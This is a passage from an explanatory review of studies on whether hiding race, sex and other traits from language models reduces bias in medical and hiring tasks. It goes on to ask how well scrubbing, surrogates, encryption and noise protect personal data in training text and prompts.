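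The researchers also showed ten of the Boston notes to 42 doctors, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that human supervisors probably wouldn't notice a model relying on race. But they had picked four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was uncertain. The model would therefore also have scored only about half on these notes, so the survey doesn't show that it identifies race better than doctors do.

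They then simulated a biased treatment decision using real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults. Half the patients in each group needed the treatment, and the simulated doctors gave it more often to White patients. A model trained on these decisions but not told anyone's race reproduced part of the bias. A gap of 10 points in the training data became about 3 points in its recommendations, and a gap of 30 became nearly 10.

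Adam and colleagues present this result as a warning that hiding race isn't enough. It also suggests that hiding race can help a lot, because about two thirds of the gap disappeared. This assumes that a model told each patient's race would have reproduced the whole gap, and they don't report that comparison.

### Stating the trait or leaving it out

In December 2024, Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, compared health predictions with and without stated demographic details. GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and a small Llama 3 model read hospital notes and predicted whether each patient would die within a year or return to hospital within 90 days. The researchers chose 500 test notes for each task so that true outcomes were roughly balanced between groups. The table shows how much less often each model predicted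 a good outcome for Black patients than for White patients, in percentage points:

| Prediction | Model | Details not stated | Details stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | GPT-4 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Death | Claude 3 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Death | Llama 3 | 8.3 | 17.6 |
| Return to hospital | GPT-4 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Return to hospital | Claude 3 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Return to hospital | Llama 3 | 9.3 | 26.7 |

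Every model predicted worse outcomes for Black patients even when the prompt didn't state their race. Leaving out demographic details at least halved Llama's gap but slightly widened GPT-4's. Claude's gap in predicting death was smaller when the prompt included the details, but its accuracy also fell from 72.6% to 50.8%, about the same as guessing, so this was no improvement. The study compared prompts with and without added details, but the notes themselves may still have mentioned a patient's sex or background.

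Zhou and colleagues also asked the models to guess people's race from transcripts of role-played conversations. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was right 75.2% of the time when the person was greeting a new neighbour and 78.8% when they were complaining to a landlord. Llama scored about 60%. Claude refused, so the test couldn't measure its accuracy.

In one case, Llama's explanation for labeling a speaker African American included short sentences and anger about a leak. An expert on African American English told the researchers that even the explanation's claims about the dialect were wrong. Hiding a trait can therefore leave a model with a stereotyped guess instead of a fact, although the study didn't establish that such guesses affected the health predictions.

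### Grammatical gender in French

The best case for hiding these attributes comes from *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, March 2026), a French study that gave models social details from hospital notes, such as occupation, marital status and smoking. French job titles and adjectives often reveal a person's gender, so a note that calls a patient "infirmière" (nurse) shows that she is a woman. The models guessed each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain. The bias score measures how far the guesses typically were from 4, so its maximum is 3.

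To find out what the models were relying on, the researchers tested four of them on 100 patients. Each model read the full text, then only the relevant sentences, then a list of the extracted facts, all with the gender markers left in. Last came the same list without the markers. The middle column gives the range of scores across the first three forms:

| Model | Score with gender markers | Score without them |
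| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.51 to 2.60 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.35 to 2.48 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.34 to 2.35 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.85 to 1.89 | 0.96 |

Shortening the text and turning it into a list made little difference. Scores fell markedly only when the researchers removed the gender markers, for example by writing "infirmier/infirmière" for every nurse. These conditions are close to ideal for hiding gender, because the models relied heavily on the markers and the neutral job title describes the patient's work just as well.

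Not all of the drop is a reduction in prejudice. A model that reads "infirmière" and answers "female" has correctly understood the word's grammatical gender. The score also doesn't measure decisions about care. Even without the markers, most of the nine models in the main experiment associated manual workers with men and homemakers with women. Turning notes into lists discarded some facts. In the study's example, the list leaves out that the patient uses a walking frame.

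Telling a model to ignore the markers was less reliable than removing them. Qwen answered "uncertain" every time, but about 80% of Llama's responses didn't follow the instruction.

### Job applications without names

Deleting names and gendered words from a text can fail to hide gender if a model was given the person's name when it wrote the text. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from 30 real, anonymous profiles, pairing each profile with 40 invented applicants' names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still tell résumés written for men from those written for women, with an AUC of 0.900 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its performance was close to chance at telling résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names.

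The most consistent clue was the word used for a specialist. GPT-4o-mini tended to use the neutral "Fachkraft" for women and a gendered word such as "Fachmann" for men. The software changed "Fachmann" to "Fach-mann/-frau" but left "Fachkraft" alone, so the difference remained. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt when they ask a model to write a résumé.

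Résumés can also reveal ethnicity and gender through the details they list. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used 4,100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, made by adding different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to otherwise identical applications. Models identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, inferring ethnicity mainly from the languages and gender from hobbies and activities. Across 18 models, résumés with details associated with Chinese and White men tended to do better. The researchers chose stereotypical details, so ethnicity and gender may be harder to infer from real résumés.

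Deleting the languages a candidate speaks from a résumé wouldn't be enough to hide their background. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 invented résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés all listed English as the only language and differed only in a section on topics like community work and interests. On average, the models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but with the faintest clues their success ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%.

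Yet recognising a candidate's background hardly affected the models' suitability scores, which differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority candidates and matching Anglo candidates. The models seemed to discriminate only when Chen and Xiao made them choose between two résumés and forbade ties. They then selected minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, but the difference disappeared when ties were allowed.

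Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so forced choices can't explain the bias they found. Differences between the candidates may partly explain why the studies' results differ. Tan's candidates had small weaknesses, while Chen and Xiao's met every essential requirement. Most of the models shortlisted all of Chen and Xiao's candidates. Irrelevant details can more easily affect a decision about a borderline candidate. Tan's shortlisting measure also counted only résumés that tied for the top score, so a one-point difference could exclude someone.

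Some clues to attributes such as race and sex are harder to delete because employers want the information. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that recent models showed less bias based on stated race and gender but still showed bias linked to applicants' education.

### Sex and age in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran the fullest test with clinical prompts. They built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from real hospital data, each pair differing only in the patient's sex and an invented first name. Five models rated how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then removed the name, sex and age and ran the cases again.

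The table shows results before and after removal. The ratio compares how often the woman in a pair got the less urgent rating with how often the man did, so 1 means this happened equally often to both. Agreement with the hospital's own ratings is 1 if perfect and 0 if no better than chance.

| Model | Pairs rated differently (%) | Ratio | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7 → 0.5 | 1.34 → 1.22 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
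| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9 → 4.8 | 1.11 → 0.99 | 0.458 → 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 → 11.9 | 2.15 → 1.00 | 0.535 → 0.446 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7 → 13.5 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.496 → 0.456 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8 → 63.5 | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.436 → 0.208 |

DeepSeek improved most. Before removal, it gave the woman the less urgent rating more than twice as often as the man. Among pairs with chest pain, the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 cases and the man in 10. After removal, women and men got the less urgent rating equally often overall. Gemini's remaining ratio of 1.22 means little because it comes from fewer than 50 pairs.

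Removing the name, sex and age should have made the text of the two cases in each pair identical, so any remaining differences should be random variation, not bias. Nemotron's 63.5% suggests that the model was too unstable to use for triage, regardless of which patient details it was given.

Agreement with the hospital fell for all five models, slightly for Gemini and by more than half for Nemotron. Some of the drop probably came from removing age, which matters in judging urgency. Lower agreement doesn't always mean worse care, since the hospital's staff may themselves have underrated how urgent some women's cases were. The study excluded obstetric patients, for whom hiding sex could be most dangerous.

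Telling the models to ignore demographics wasn't a reliable substitute for hiding them. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, at 2.12, and the share of pairs that Mistral rated differently rose from 12.7% to 34.3%.

Other models and tasks may show no bias to remove. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, either stating a patient's race and sex or implying them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and pain ratings for every group were equivalent to within one point out of ten. The results for opioids were less certain, and a smaller study in the same paper couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

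The choice of model mattered far more. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings, and hiding his race and sex would not reduce that variation.

### When the right answer depends on the trait

Doctors often estimate how well the kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard 2021 equation, CKD-EPI, also needs the patient's age and sex. With a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, a man of 25 scores about 86, which is close to normal. A woman of 70 with the same result scores about 49, and a score that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease. A model that receives only the blood test result can't identify which patient needs a lower dose of a drug.

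The 2021 version of the equation still adjusts for sex but, unlike earlier versions, not for race. A hospital could therefore remove race from a question about kidney function without making the answer less accurate, but removing sex would reduce its accuracy.

Ancestry still matters for some drugs. The US label for the epilepsy drug carbamazepine recommends a genetic test for patients whose ancestry makes them more likely to carry a particular gene variant, mainly people of Asian descent. The variant raises the risk of a dangerous skin reaction. A model can assess this risk without the patient's ancestry if the test result is already in the record.

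None of the experiments above measured how often models get such questions wrong once the trait is removed. Zhou and colleagues included 175 medical exam questions aimed at particular ethnic groups, but they don't report how the results compare when the ethnicity is removed.

### Assumed patients

A model may also supply a patient's sex or race when the prompt omits them. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B, a small open model, to write 1,000 patient descriptions for each of several diseases. The prompts did not specify the patient's sex or race.

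| Disease and group | Share of the model's patients | Share of US patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcoidosis, women | 98% | about 64% |
| Multiple sclerosis, women | 94% | about 76% |
| Sarcoidosis, Black people | 69% | about 38% |
| Hepatitis B, Asian people | 74% | about 21% |

A model that always picks the more likely sex will turn a 64% majority into nearly 100%. The prompts required full demographic details, so the model had to choose a sex. The result doesn't prove that the model implicitly treats the patient as a woman when it reads a note about sarcoidosis with the sex removed.

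A second experiment suggests that such an assumption could change a model's judgments. Ahsan and colleagues took notes about women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with "patient", and altered the model's internal numbers so that it represented the patient as male or female. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when it represented patients as female. A similar test of race found a difference of 8.25 points between patients represented as Black and as White. Both differences varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

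Stating the trait doesn't always prevent these mistakes. In an example from Ngo and colleagues, the record described the patient as male, but a model still suggested menstrual problems as a possible diagnosis.

### When to hide a trait

Hiding an attribute such as race or sex is most likely to help when changing only its label changes the model's answer, the task doesn't need the label, and few other words reveal the attribute. An employer can test the first condition by swapping the label on a sample of applications and running each several times to avoid mistaking random variation for bias. It should then remove the attribute before any model summarises or rewrites the application.

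Hiding a trait such as race or sex does little if the model already treats the groups alike, or if it relies on other details that reveal the trait. Deleting those details as well may help in hiring, where hobbies rarely matter. In medicine, it could mean deleting a diagnosis of sickle cell disease, which affects treatment, so correcting the biased decisions in the training data would be safer.

Hiding a trait does harm when the right answer depends on it, or when the model guesses it wrongly. A hospital should therefore decide whether to hide each trait separately for each task. It might leave race out of a triage prompt but keep age and sex, then check whether the model underrates women's symptoms.

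That check requires the hospital to keep the hidden traits in records the model can't access. If the hospital deletes race from every record, it can no longer find out whether Black patients are waiting longer.

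## How much privacy removal buys

Developers and hospitals scrub text to reduce the risk that a model will repeat personal details from its training data, and the risk that someone who receives a scrubbed document or prompt will work out who it describes. Scrubbing works well against the first risk when the software finds the details. It does much less against the second, because people can recognise someone from circumstances that aren't on any list of identifiers.

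Suppose a hospital trains a model on Ruth Cole's notes. A stranger using the model might see her name next to her illness. If the hospital removes her name and shares the notes with researchers, a stranger is unlikely to recognise her, but a neighbour who knows that she fainted one July and takes insulin might.

### What a trained model repeats

Lukas and colleagues measured the first risk in 2023 with GPT-2 models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities, then tested how many personal details an outsider could recover just by querying the models. They compared unprotected models with models trained on scrubbed text and models trained with differential privacy.

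Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. A training program enforces it by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. The limit depends on a number called ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

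These are the results for a model with 774 million parameters trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with ε set to 8:

| Test | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal details extracted from the model | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden detail recovered from the rest of its sentence | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden detail picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
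| Recognising sentences from the training data (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

With 100 candidates, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so the outsider did no better than chance after scrubbing. Differential privacy leaked a little information. At ε = 8, the formula allows probabilities to differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, so the measured protection was much stronger than the guaranteed minimum.

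The zeros that Lukas and colleagues report for scrubbing may understate leakage, because the same software scrubbed the training text and counted the leaks. If it missed a name in the training text, it would probably also miss that name in the model's output. They cite a test in which such software found only 77% of identifying details unless researchers first trained it on labelled examples. The zeros show that a model doesn't repeat what the software removed, which is close to true by definition.

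Even after scrubbing, the outsider could also tell fairly well whether a particular sentence came from the training data. That could reveal a person's diagnosis if, for example, all the training data came from cancer patients. Differential privacy reduced the outsider's accuracy to chance, but it protects individual records, not facts that appear in many of them. If ten colleagues email one another about Jane's diagnosis, limiting each email's influence may not keep the diagnosis out of the model. Without protection, a detail that appeared twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often.

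Both defences made the model worse at predicting text, but some of that loss is unavoidable, because a model that can't produce names will do badly on text full of names. Just hiding personal details in the unprotected model's output raised its perplexity from 9 to 14. Larger models leaked more. The outsider extracted 9% of the details from the smallest model and 23% from the one in the table, which is still tiny by current standards.

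### When one person's data affects another's

People may ask a company to delete their data, and a company may add new data whenever it retrains a model. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) tested how such changes affect everyone else in the training data. The researchers inserted email addresses into encyclopedia passages, using each address only once, and fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 model on the passages. They then generated text from 25,000 prompts and searched it for addresses from the training data.

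The researchers removed every address they had found and retrained the model from the same starting point. The model stopped producing the removed addresses but produced others that it hadn't the first time. It took four rounds of removal and retraining before the same prompts produced no more addresses, and other prompts might still have produced some.

Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. In all five trials, models retrained after a removal revealed more unique addresses than models retrained on unchanged data, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses were already fairly predictable to the original model, so it was probably close to revealing them.

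Borkar and colleagues studied the effect of adding addresses to training data instead of removing them. They trained ten models, the first on a tenth of the addresses, the second on two tenths, and so on. With one common way of generating text, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Every model's training data included the first tenth, and the number of those addresses they extracted rose more than sevenfold as they added other people's. With a more predictable way of generating text, the total number extracted still rose substantially, but no faster than the number of addresses in the training data.

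The model did not output some addresses when it first trained on them, but did after later training. Overlapping names seem to be one cause. When the researchers removed later text that shared names with 177 of these addresses and retrained the model, it output only ten of them.

These results mean that a company that deletes one customer's email address can't assume its other customers are as safe as before. The problem is smaller when a company scrubs a whole collection, because models trained on fewer addresses leaked fewer of them. The study covered only email addresses and models with at most eight billion parameters, so it doesn't show how large these effects would be in a leading model today.

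### Finding a person in scrubbed records

The neighbour who looks for Ruth Cole doesn't need a model to leak anything, because the hospital has handed over the notes. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation. Software splits each original record into single claims, such as "She does not drink alcohol". It picks three at random and rewords them to represent what an acquaintance might know. It then searches the scrubbed collection for the record that best fits them.

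A language model then judges how much of the original record's information the matched record still contains. The resulting score ranges from 0 (all of it) to 1 (none of it). When three of the researchers judged 580 claims, the model's ratings correlated closely with theirs.

Xin and colleagues ran the test on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams that each describe a patient. After Microsoft's Azure tool for removing PII had processed the descriptions, the score was 0.26, so the team reports that the tool failed to protect 74% of the information.

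The 74% figure is the average share of information available per record, not the share of patients who could be identified. The tool reduced that average from 85% to 74%. The 85% corresponds to the score of 0.15 that untouched text received on the main measure, partly because some searches failed. On a separate measure, the search found the right record 92% of the time on untouched text and 79% of the time after the tool had run. The three claims alone, without any records to search, revealed about 20% of the information.

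The tool removed 99% of explicit identifiers, as counted by its own detector. Most of what remained was symptoms, habits and test results, which a hospital wants researchers to have. A model answered 67% of the exam questions correctly when given the scrubbed descriptions, compared with 69% when given the originals. Much of the "unprotected" information is therefore the reason for sharing the records, and it becomes a privacy problem once someone can connect it to a person.

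The test makes that connection fairly easy because it assumes that the acquaintance can obtain the whole collection, that the person is in it, and that all three known facts appear in the person's record. However, a better search might find more matches. The result also depends on which facts the acquaintance knows. After the tool had run, the first three claims in a description, which often include age and sex, led to the right record 62% of the time, compared with 82% for the last three, which are often test results.

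The same tool also scored 0.26 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, where correct matches fell from 97% to 82%. So the problem isn't limited to medical exams, which have unusually dense descriptions.

### The cost of stronger protection

Xin and colleagues tried stronger methods on the same exam questions. In one, GPT-4o guessed traits such as the patient's age and occupation, then rewrote the text to remove the clues to those traits, and repeated this three times. In another, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the patient descriptions and had it write new ones to share in place of the originals. They did this with and without differential privacy.

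| Treatment of the patient descriptions | Information still available | Exam questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Azure's tool | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o removes details and paraphrases | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o guesses traits and removes clues | 47% | 62% |
| New descriptions, no differential privacy | 48% | 61% |
| New descriptions, ε = 1024 | 10% | 42% |
| New descriptions, ε = 3 | 8% | 41% |
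| Description deleted | not measured | 44% |

Differential privacy gave by far the best protection, but the model did slightly worse on the exam with the new descriptions than with no description at all, even though GPT-2 had received the question and its correct answer before writing each description. One invented patient was in good general health but had tenderness throughout his back, arms and legs.

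At ε = 1024, the mathematical guarantee is loose enough to be practically meaningless, yet measured leakage still fell from 48% to 10%, probably because the noise had made the text too incoherent to carry much information about anyone. Xin and colleagues warn that these losses reflect one method, and that better ways of generating private text may lose less. GPT-2 was also an old model by 2025, and weak at generating text.

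Software can also add noise to a prompt, but Ganesh and colleagues point out that this may still reveal a lot. If it replaces a drug's name with a similar drug's, a reader can still infer what kind of illness the user has. They looked at 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts. None used differential privacy, and close to half relied on running a model on the user's own machine.

### Names that the software misses

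An average can hide large differences between patients. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine de-identification tools on 16 sets of names that differed by gender, race and popularity. Inserting the names into 100 templates based on real hospital discharge records produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names.

Most of the tools showed statistically significant gaps on most of these dimensions. On average, they were better at recognising rare names of White people than more popular names of Asian people. The tools had trouble with names that are also English words, regardless of the person's race, because software can easily mistake a surname such as "Young" for an adjective. Most tools also did worse when the gender suggested by a name conflicted with the rest of the note.

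With so many mentions, even a small gap can be statistically significant. The differences between tools were much larger than the study's bias scores for individual tools. For example, the language package spaCy found 63% of the names, while another tool, flair, found 97% and had a smaller racial gap. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned spaCy and one other tool on clinical text with more varied names, both improved overall and became less biased.

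In February 2026, Zambare and colleagues changed addresses, telephone numbers and other identifiers as well as names, and found larger gaps. Their fine-tuned BERT model missed one in a hundred American-style identifiers but one in four Bengali-style ones. If 5% of a hospital's identifiers were in the Bengali style, the model's overall recall would still be about 98%, so the hospital might never notice the gap.

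Llama 3.3 performed much more evenly, finding 95% to 97% of the identifiers from each of five language backgrounds, but it also removed more harmless text. Rates for men's and women's names generally differed by less than five percentage points.

The gap between language backgrounds seems fairly easy to fix. BERT trained on several styles of identifier found at least 98% of the identifiers from each of the five backgrounds, even when the researchers left that background out of the training data. However, they generated all the identifiers with one piece of software, and real records are probably more varied.

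### The price of removing more

A tool may score well on a redaction test without protecting anyone's privacy. *RedactionBench* (2026) notes that the three main public collections for testing PII tools each use their own list of labels, so a high score may only show that a tool follows those labels.

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) counts facts instead. It lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 texts, mostly company and government emails, and pairs the texts with 187 policies, such as keeping instructors' names or investment details confidential. It measures security as the share of sensitive facts that a reader can no longer infer after redaction, and utility as the share of other facts that a reader can still infer.

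The researchers had 11 language models redact the texts. Masking removes sensitive words and phrases, while rewriting rephrases the text to hide sensitive facts, and a model can rewrite its own result a second time. This table gives security first and utility second, in per cent:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 44.6 / 78.3 | 38.9 / 80.2 | 41.8 / 75.8 |
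| One rewrite | 59.5 / 68.6 | 72.3 / 48.7 | 63.4 / 57.2 |
| Two rewrites | 68.5 / 55.8 | 77.1 / 45.6 | 80.9 / 37.6 |

These figures show roughly how much utility the models lost per point of security gained. Claude lost about half a point of utility per point of security with masking, 0.65 when moving from masking to one rewrite, and 1.4 when adding a second rewrite. GPT-5-mini's loss also rose with each step, from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.1. GPT-5 was an exception, as its second rewrite lost less utility per point of security than its first, but added less than five points of security.

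GPT-5-mini had the highest security of any model, at 80.9%. It still left about a fifth of the sensitive facts in place and lost more than three fifths of the harmless ones.

Removing sensitive content makes text much less useful partly because sensitive and harmless facts appear in the same sentences. In one email, a man asks for help financing a block of 134 apartments without personal guarantees from the investors. If a policy protects investment details, software can't hide the terms he wants without making his question unclear.

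The tradeoff between privacy and utility may be different for personal details, since only 36 of the texts came from individuals and many of the policies protect business or government secrets. The utility measure also gives every harmless fact equal weight, whether or not anyone needs it. Another language model judged which facts a reader could still infer. It made few errors in checks, but its training data may have included some of these public emails, so it could have used memorized details that the redaction had removed.

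### What partial protection still does

Most people who see a scrubbed document aren't trying to identify anyone. An engineer who opens an error log to fix a fault would see Ruth Cole's name next to her diagnosis. If her name is removed, he doesn't learn whose diagnosis it is. Her neighbour might still recognise her from the remaining details, but far fewer people could do that than could read her name.

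Removing identifiers also prevents harms that the re-identification test hardly measures. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their score is less meaningful for information such as social security numbers. Deleting one such number from a long medical record barely changes how much information the record contains, but it could keep a thief from opening an account in the patient's name.

Partial protection can also satisfy a legal duty. HIPAA's Safe Harbor route requires a hospital to remove the listed identifiers, but not to ensure that no acquaintance could recognise the patient. A tool that misses names falls short of this requirement, and Xiao and colleagues point out that failing to remove the information of certain groups would violate it.

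European law is stricter. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft criteria for anonymity, records would at least need closer analysis if a search can match them to the right person four times out of five. A hospital that can't remove more without ruining the notes could still limit who receives them and forbid recipients to try to identify patients.

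## Whether replacing details avoids the loss

Replacing a detail usually hurts performance less than deleting it, provided the model only needs to know what kind of detail it was, which person is which, or roughly how large a number is. No replacement helps when the answer depends on the true value. Some methods replace every sensitive detail, while others keep the ones needed for the answer.

### Restoring the real values in the answer

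In a writing task, much of the loss from replacing names with placeholders disappears when software puts the real names back into the model's answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, an open model, wrote cover letters, emails and personal introductions from 150 invented requests, and a judge model scored the answers out of 10. With the real names in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 9.95 and Llama 3.3 scored 9.8. With numbered placeholders in the prompt and the names restored in the answer, they scored 9.4 and 8.4. Both scored about 3 when the placeholders stayed in the answer. The software had hidden 97% to 99% of the names.

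The best form of placeholder depended on the model. Adding a description such as "a large software company" to each tag raised GPT-4o's score to as much as 9.7 but lowered Llama's to 8.0 or less. Models sometimes included the descriptions in their text, as in a cover letter that said the applicant lived in an East Coast city. Descriptions also made the hidden names easier to guess. GPT-4o could guess about 17% of them from prompts with plain tags, and between 38% and 54% from prompts with descriptions. Many of the names were famous, which made them easier to guess than a small firm's name would be.

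Surrogates did worst in the same test, scoring at most 8.7 with GPT-4o and 7.4 with Llama, possibly because a model writes about the surrogate as if it were real. For example, if software changes Google to Microsoft in a job application, the model might praise the company's work on Windows. When the software restores the original name, the letter wrongly credits Google with Windows.

Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, draws the opposite conclusion. On 1,123 invented queries, the versions with surrogates were 94.85% similar to the originals, compared with 81.59% for versions with unnumbered typed placeholders. But this measure compares only the queries, not the answers. Changing "Tempe" to "Springfield" in a question about pharmacies hardly alters the wording, yet it makes the answer useless. Jathanna leaves the quality of answers to a later study.

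SurrogateShield restores values in three passes. It first looks for each complete surrogate, starting with the longest. If it can't find "Ashley Wise", it looks for "Ashley" or "Wise" separately, since a model may use only the first name. It skips this second pass for names it has already restored, because otherwise it could replace the "Ashley" in "Ashley County" with the user's name. A final pass looks for near matches, in case the model misspelled something. The software also keeps a separate history of the conversation that contains only surrogates, so that a follow-up question doesn't send the real names.

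Questions about local services need different treatment, so when SurrogateShield detects one, it keeps the street and city and changes only the house number, by two to eight. But it replaces the whole address if the message mentions certain sensitive topics, including domestic violence and shelters. A woman in Tempe who asks for the nearest shelter could therefore get a list for another city. The restoration step would then change that city's name back to "Tempe", so the list would look correct.

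Surrogates seem to protect hidden values well, as do placeholders. In a small test, Jathanna asked a model to recover 196 values from 100 altered messages. The model recovered none from the versions with surrogates and three from those with placeholders.

An older paper, *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub, 2023), compared the two methods in training data, using one small model trained to summarise news and another trained to judge film reviews. The summariser scored 42.8 after training on the original text, 41.9 with surrogates and 41.6 with numbered placeholders. The film review scores, in the same order, were 88.4, 88.1 and 87.7. Surrogates had only a slight advantage over placeholders, as in clinical pretraining.

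Those scores come from text that spaCy had searched for names. With flair, a more thorough detector, the summariser's scores fell to 40.3 for surrogates and 39.1 for placeholders. Yermilov and colleagues attribute the drop to flair changing more of the text. In a separate test, flair missed 2.5% of people's names and spaCy missed 23%, although flair had been trained on the same collection of text that the test used. A replacement method can therefore look harmless partly because its detector misses many details.

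### Encrypting some values and blurring others

In *Prϵϵmpt*, a system presented in February 2026, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues treat names and quantities differently. They assume that a model needs only the format of some details, such as names, telephone numbers and card numbers, but needs at least an approximate value for others, such as an age or a salary.

Prϵϵmpt replaces details of the first kind using format-preserving encryption, which uses a secret key to turn a value into another with the same format. For example, the social security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. The user's software can reverse this with the key, so it doesn't have to store a table of real values.

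For details of the second kind, the software adds random noise that favours nearby values. The noise satisfies a relaxed form of differential privacy. For any two true values *x* and *x′* and any possible output *y*:

P(*y* given *x*) ≤ e^(ε × |*x* − *x′*|) × P(*y* given *x′*)

Suppose ε is 0.1 per year of age. Someone who sees the altered age can hardly tell whether the person is 50 or 52, because the probabilities of those two ages producing the same altered age differ by a factor of at most e^0.2, or 1.22. For 50 and 80, the factor can reach e^3, or about 20. The noise hides the person's exact age but not their generation. Salaries need a much smaller ε per dollar, because hiding a difference of a few dollars wouldn't protect anyone.

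In the researchers' example of both methods, the prompt says that Kaiser Soze is 50, earns 500,000 a year and wants the ideal retirement plan. Prϵϵmpt encrypts the name and adds noise to the two numbers, so the model might receive a prompt about Martin Webb, who is 52 and earns 485,000. The software restores "Kaiser Soze" in the model's answer but can't restore the numbers, because it hasn't kept a record of the noise. If the plan assumes retirement at 65, it gives Soze 13 years to save when he has 15. General advice about pensions would still be usable, but a calculation of his monthly contributions would be wrong.

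Replacing details should not harm translation, because a translator doesn't need to know whose name or account number appears in a letter. With GPT-4o, the BLEU score for translating English sentences containing names into German fell only slightly when the names were replaced, from 0.287 to 0.278. In questions about invented bank balances and orders, every answer was correct after the original details were restored. When only a little noise is added to balances, they usually stay on the same side of a threshold, though an account holding $2,010 could drop out of a list of those above $2,000.

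Replacing sensitive details worked better when the replacements kept the original format. GPT-4 answered all 31 questions about stored facts correctly when the details were replaced using format-preserving encryption. Its accuracy was 71% with random strings and 77% with replacements in the wrong format, such as an eight-digit ZIP code.

Noise affected calculations on company accounts more. GPT-4o's median answer was exactly right with the true figures. With noise, its median error was 2.4% at ε = 2, 4.1% at ε = 1 and 40% at ε = 0.1. A 4% error would matter on a tax return, though it may not matter when comparing two companies' growth.

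Adding noise to each number separately can also break the relationships between numbers. A longer version of the paper, *Prϵϵmpt* (2025), gives the example of a man who earns $5,000 and saves $500. Separate noise might change these to $4,700 and $560, which raises his savings rate from 10% to nearly 12%. A user can tell the software that one number depends on another, so that it adds noise only to the independent number and calculates the dependent one from the result. Finding such links automatically is harder, particularly when they aren't simple formulas.

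Restoring the original details can also introduce errors. Unless the user supplies the original prompt again, Prϵϵmpt may "decrypt" a value that it never encrypted. For example, if the model adds a bank's helpline number to its answer, Prϵϵmpt could replace the correct number with a wrong one.

### Using a vaguer description

Generalisation avoids false values by replacing details with less specific ones. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe built a gateway that rewrites a prompt until the description could fit at least five people or organisations. The term "motivated intruder" comes from the UK's privacy regulator and means a competent person who searches public records and the internet to find out whom a text describes.

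The gateway asks a language model to work through the prompt in four steps:

1. Remove sensitive details that add nothing to the request.
2. Replace direct identifiers and confidential names with consistent inventions.
3. Make remaining details vaguer, for example by changing "University of Oxford" to "a leading UK university".
4. Delete a detail if the description still seems to fit fewer than five people or organisations.

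The model then rereads the result to check whether the remaining details together identify someone. Unlike the k-anonymity of a table, the figure of five is the model's estimate, because nobody can count everyone in the world who fits a description. The researchers' human experts couldn't agree on how many people fit the description of one doctoral student in Germany with a particular speciality and publication record.

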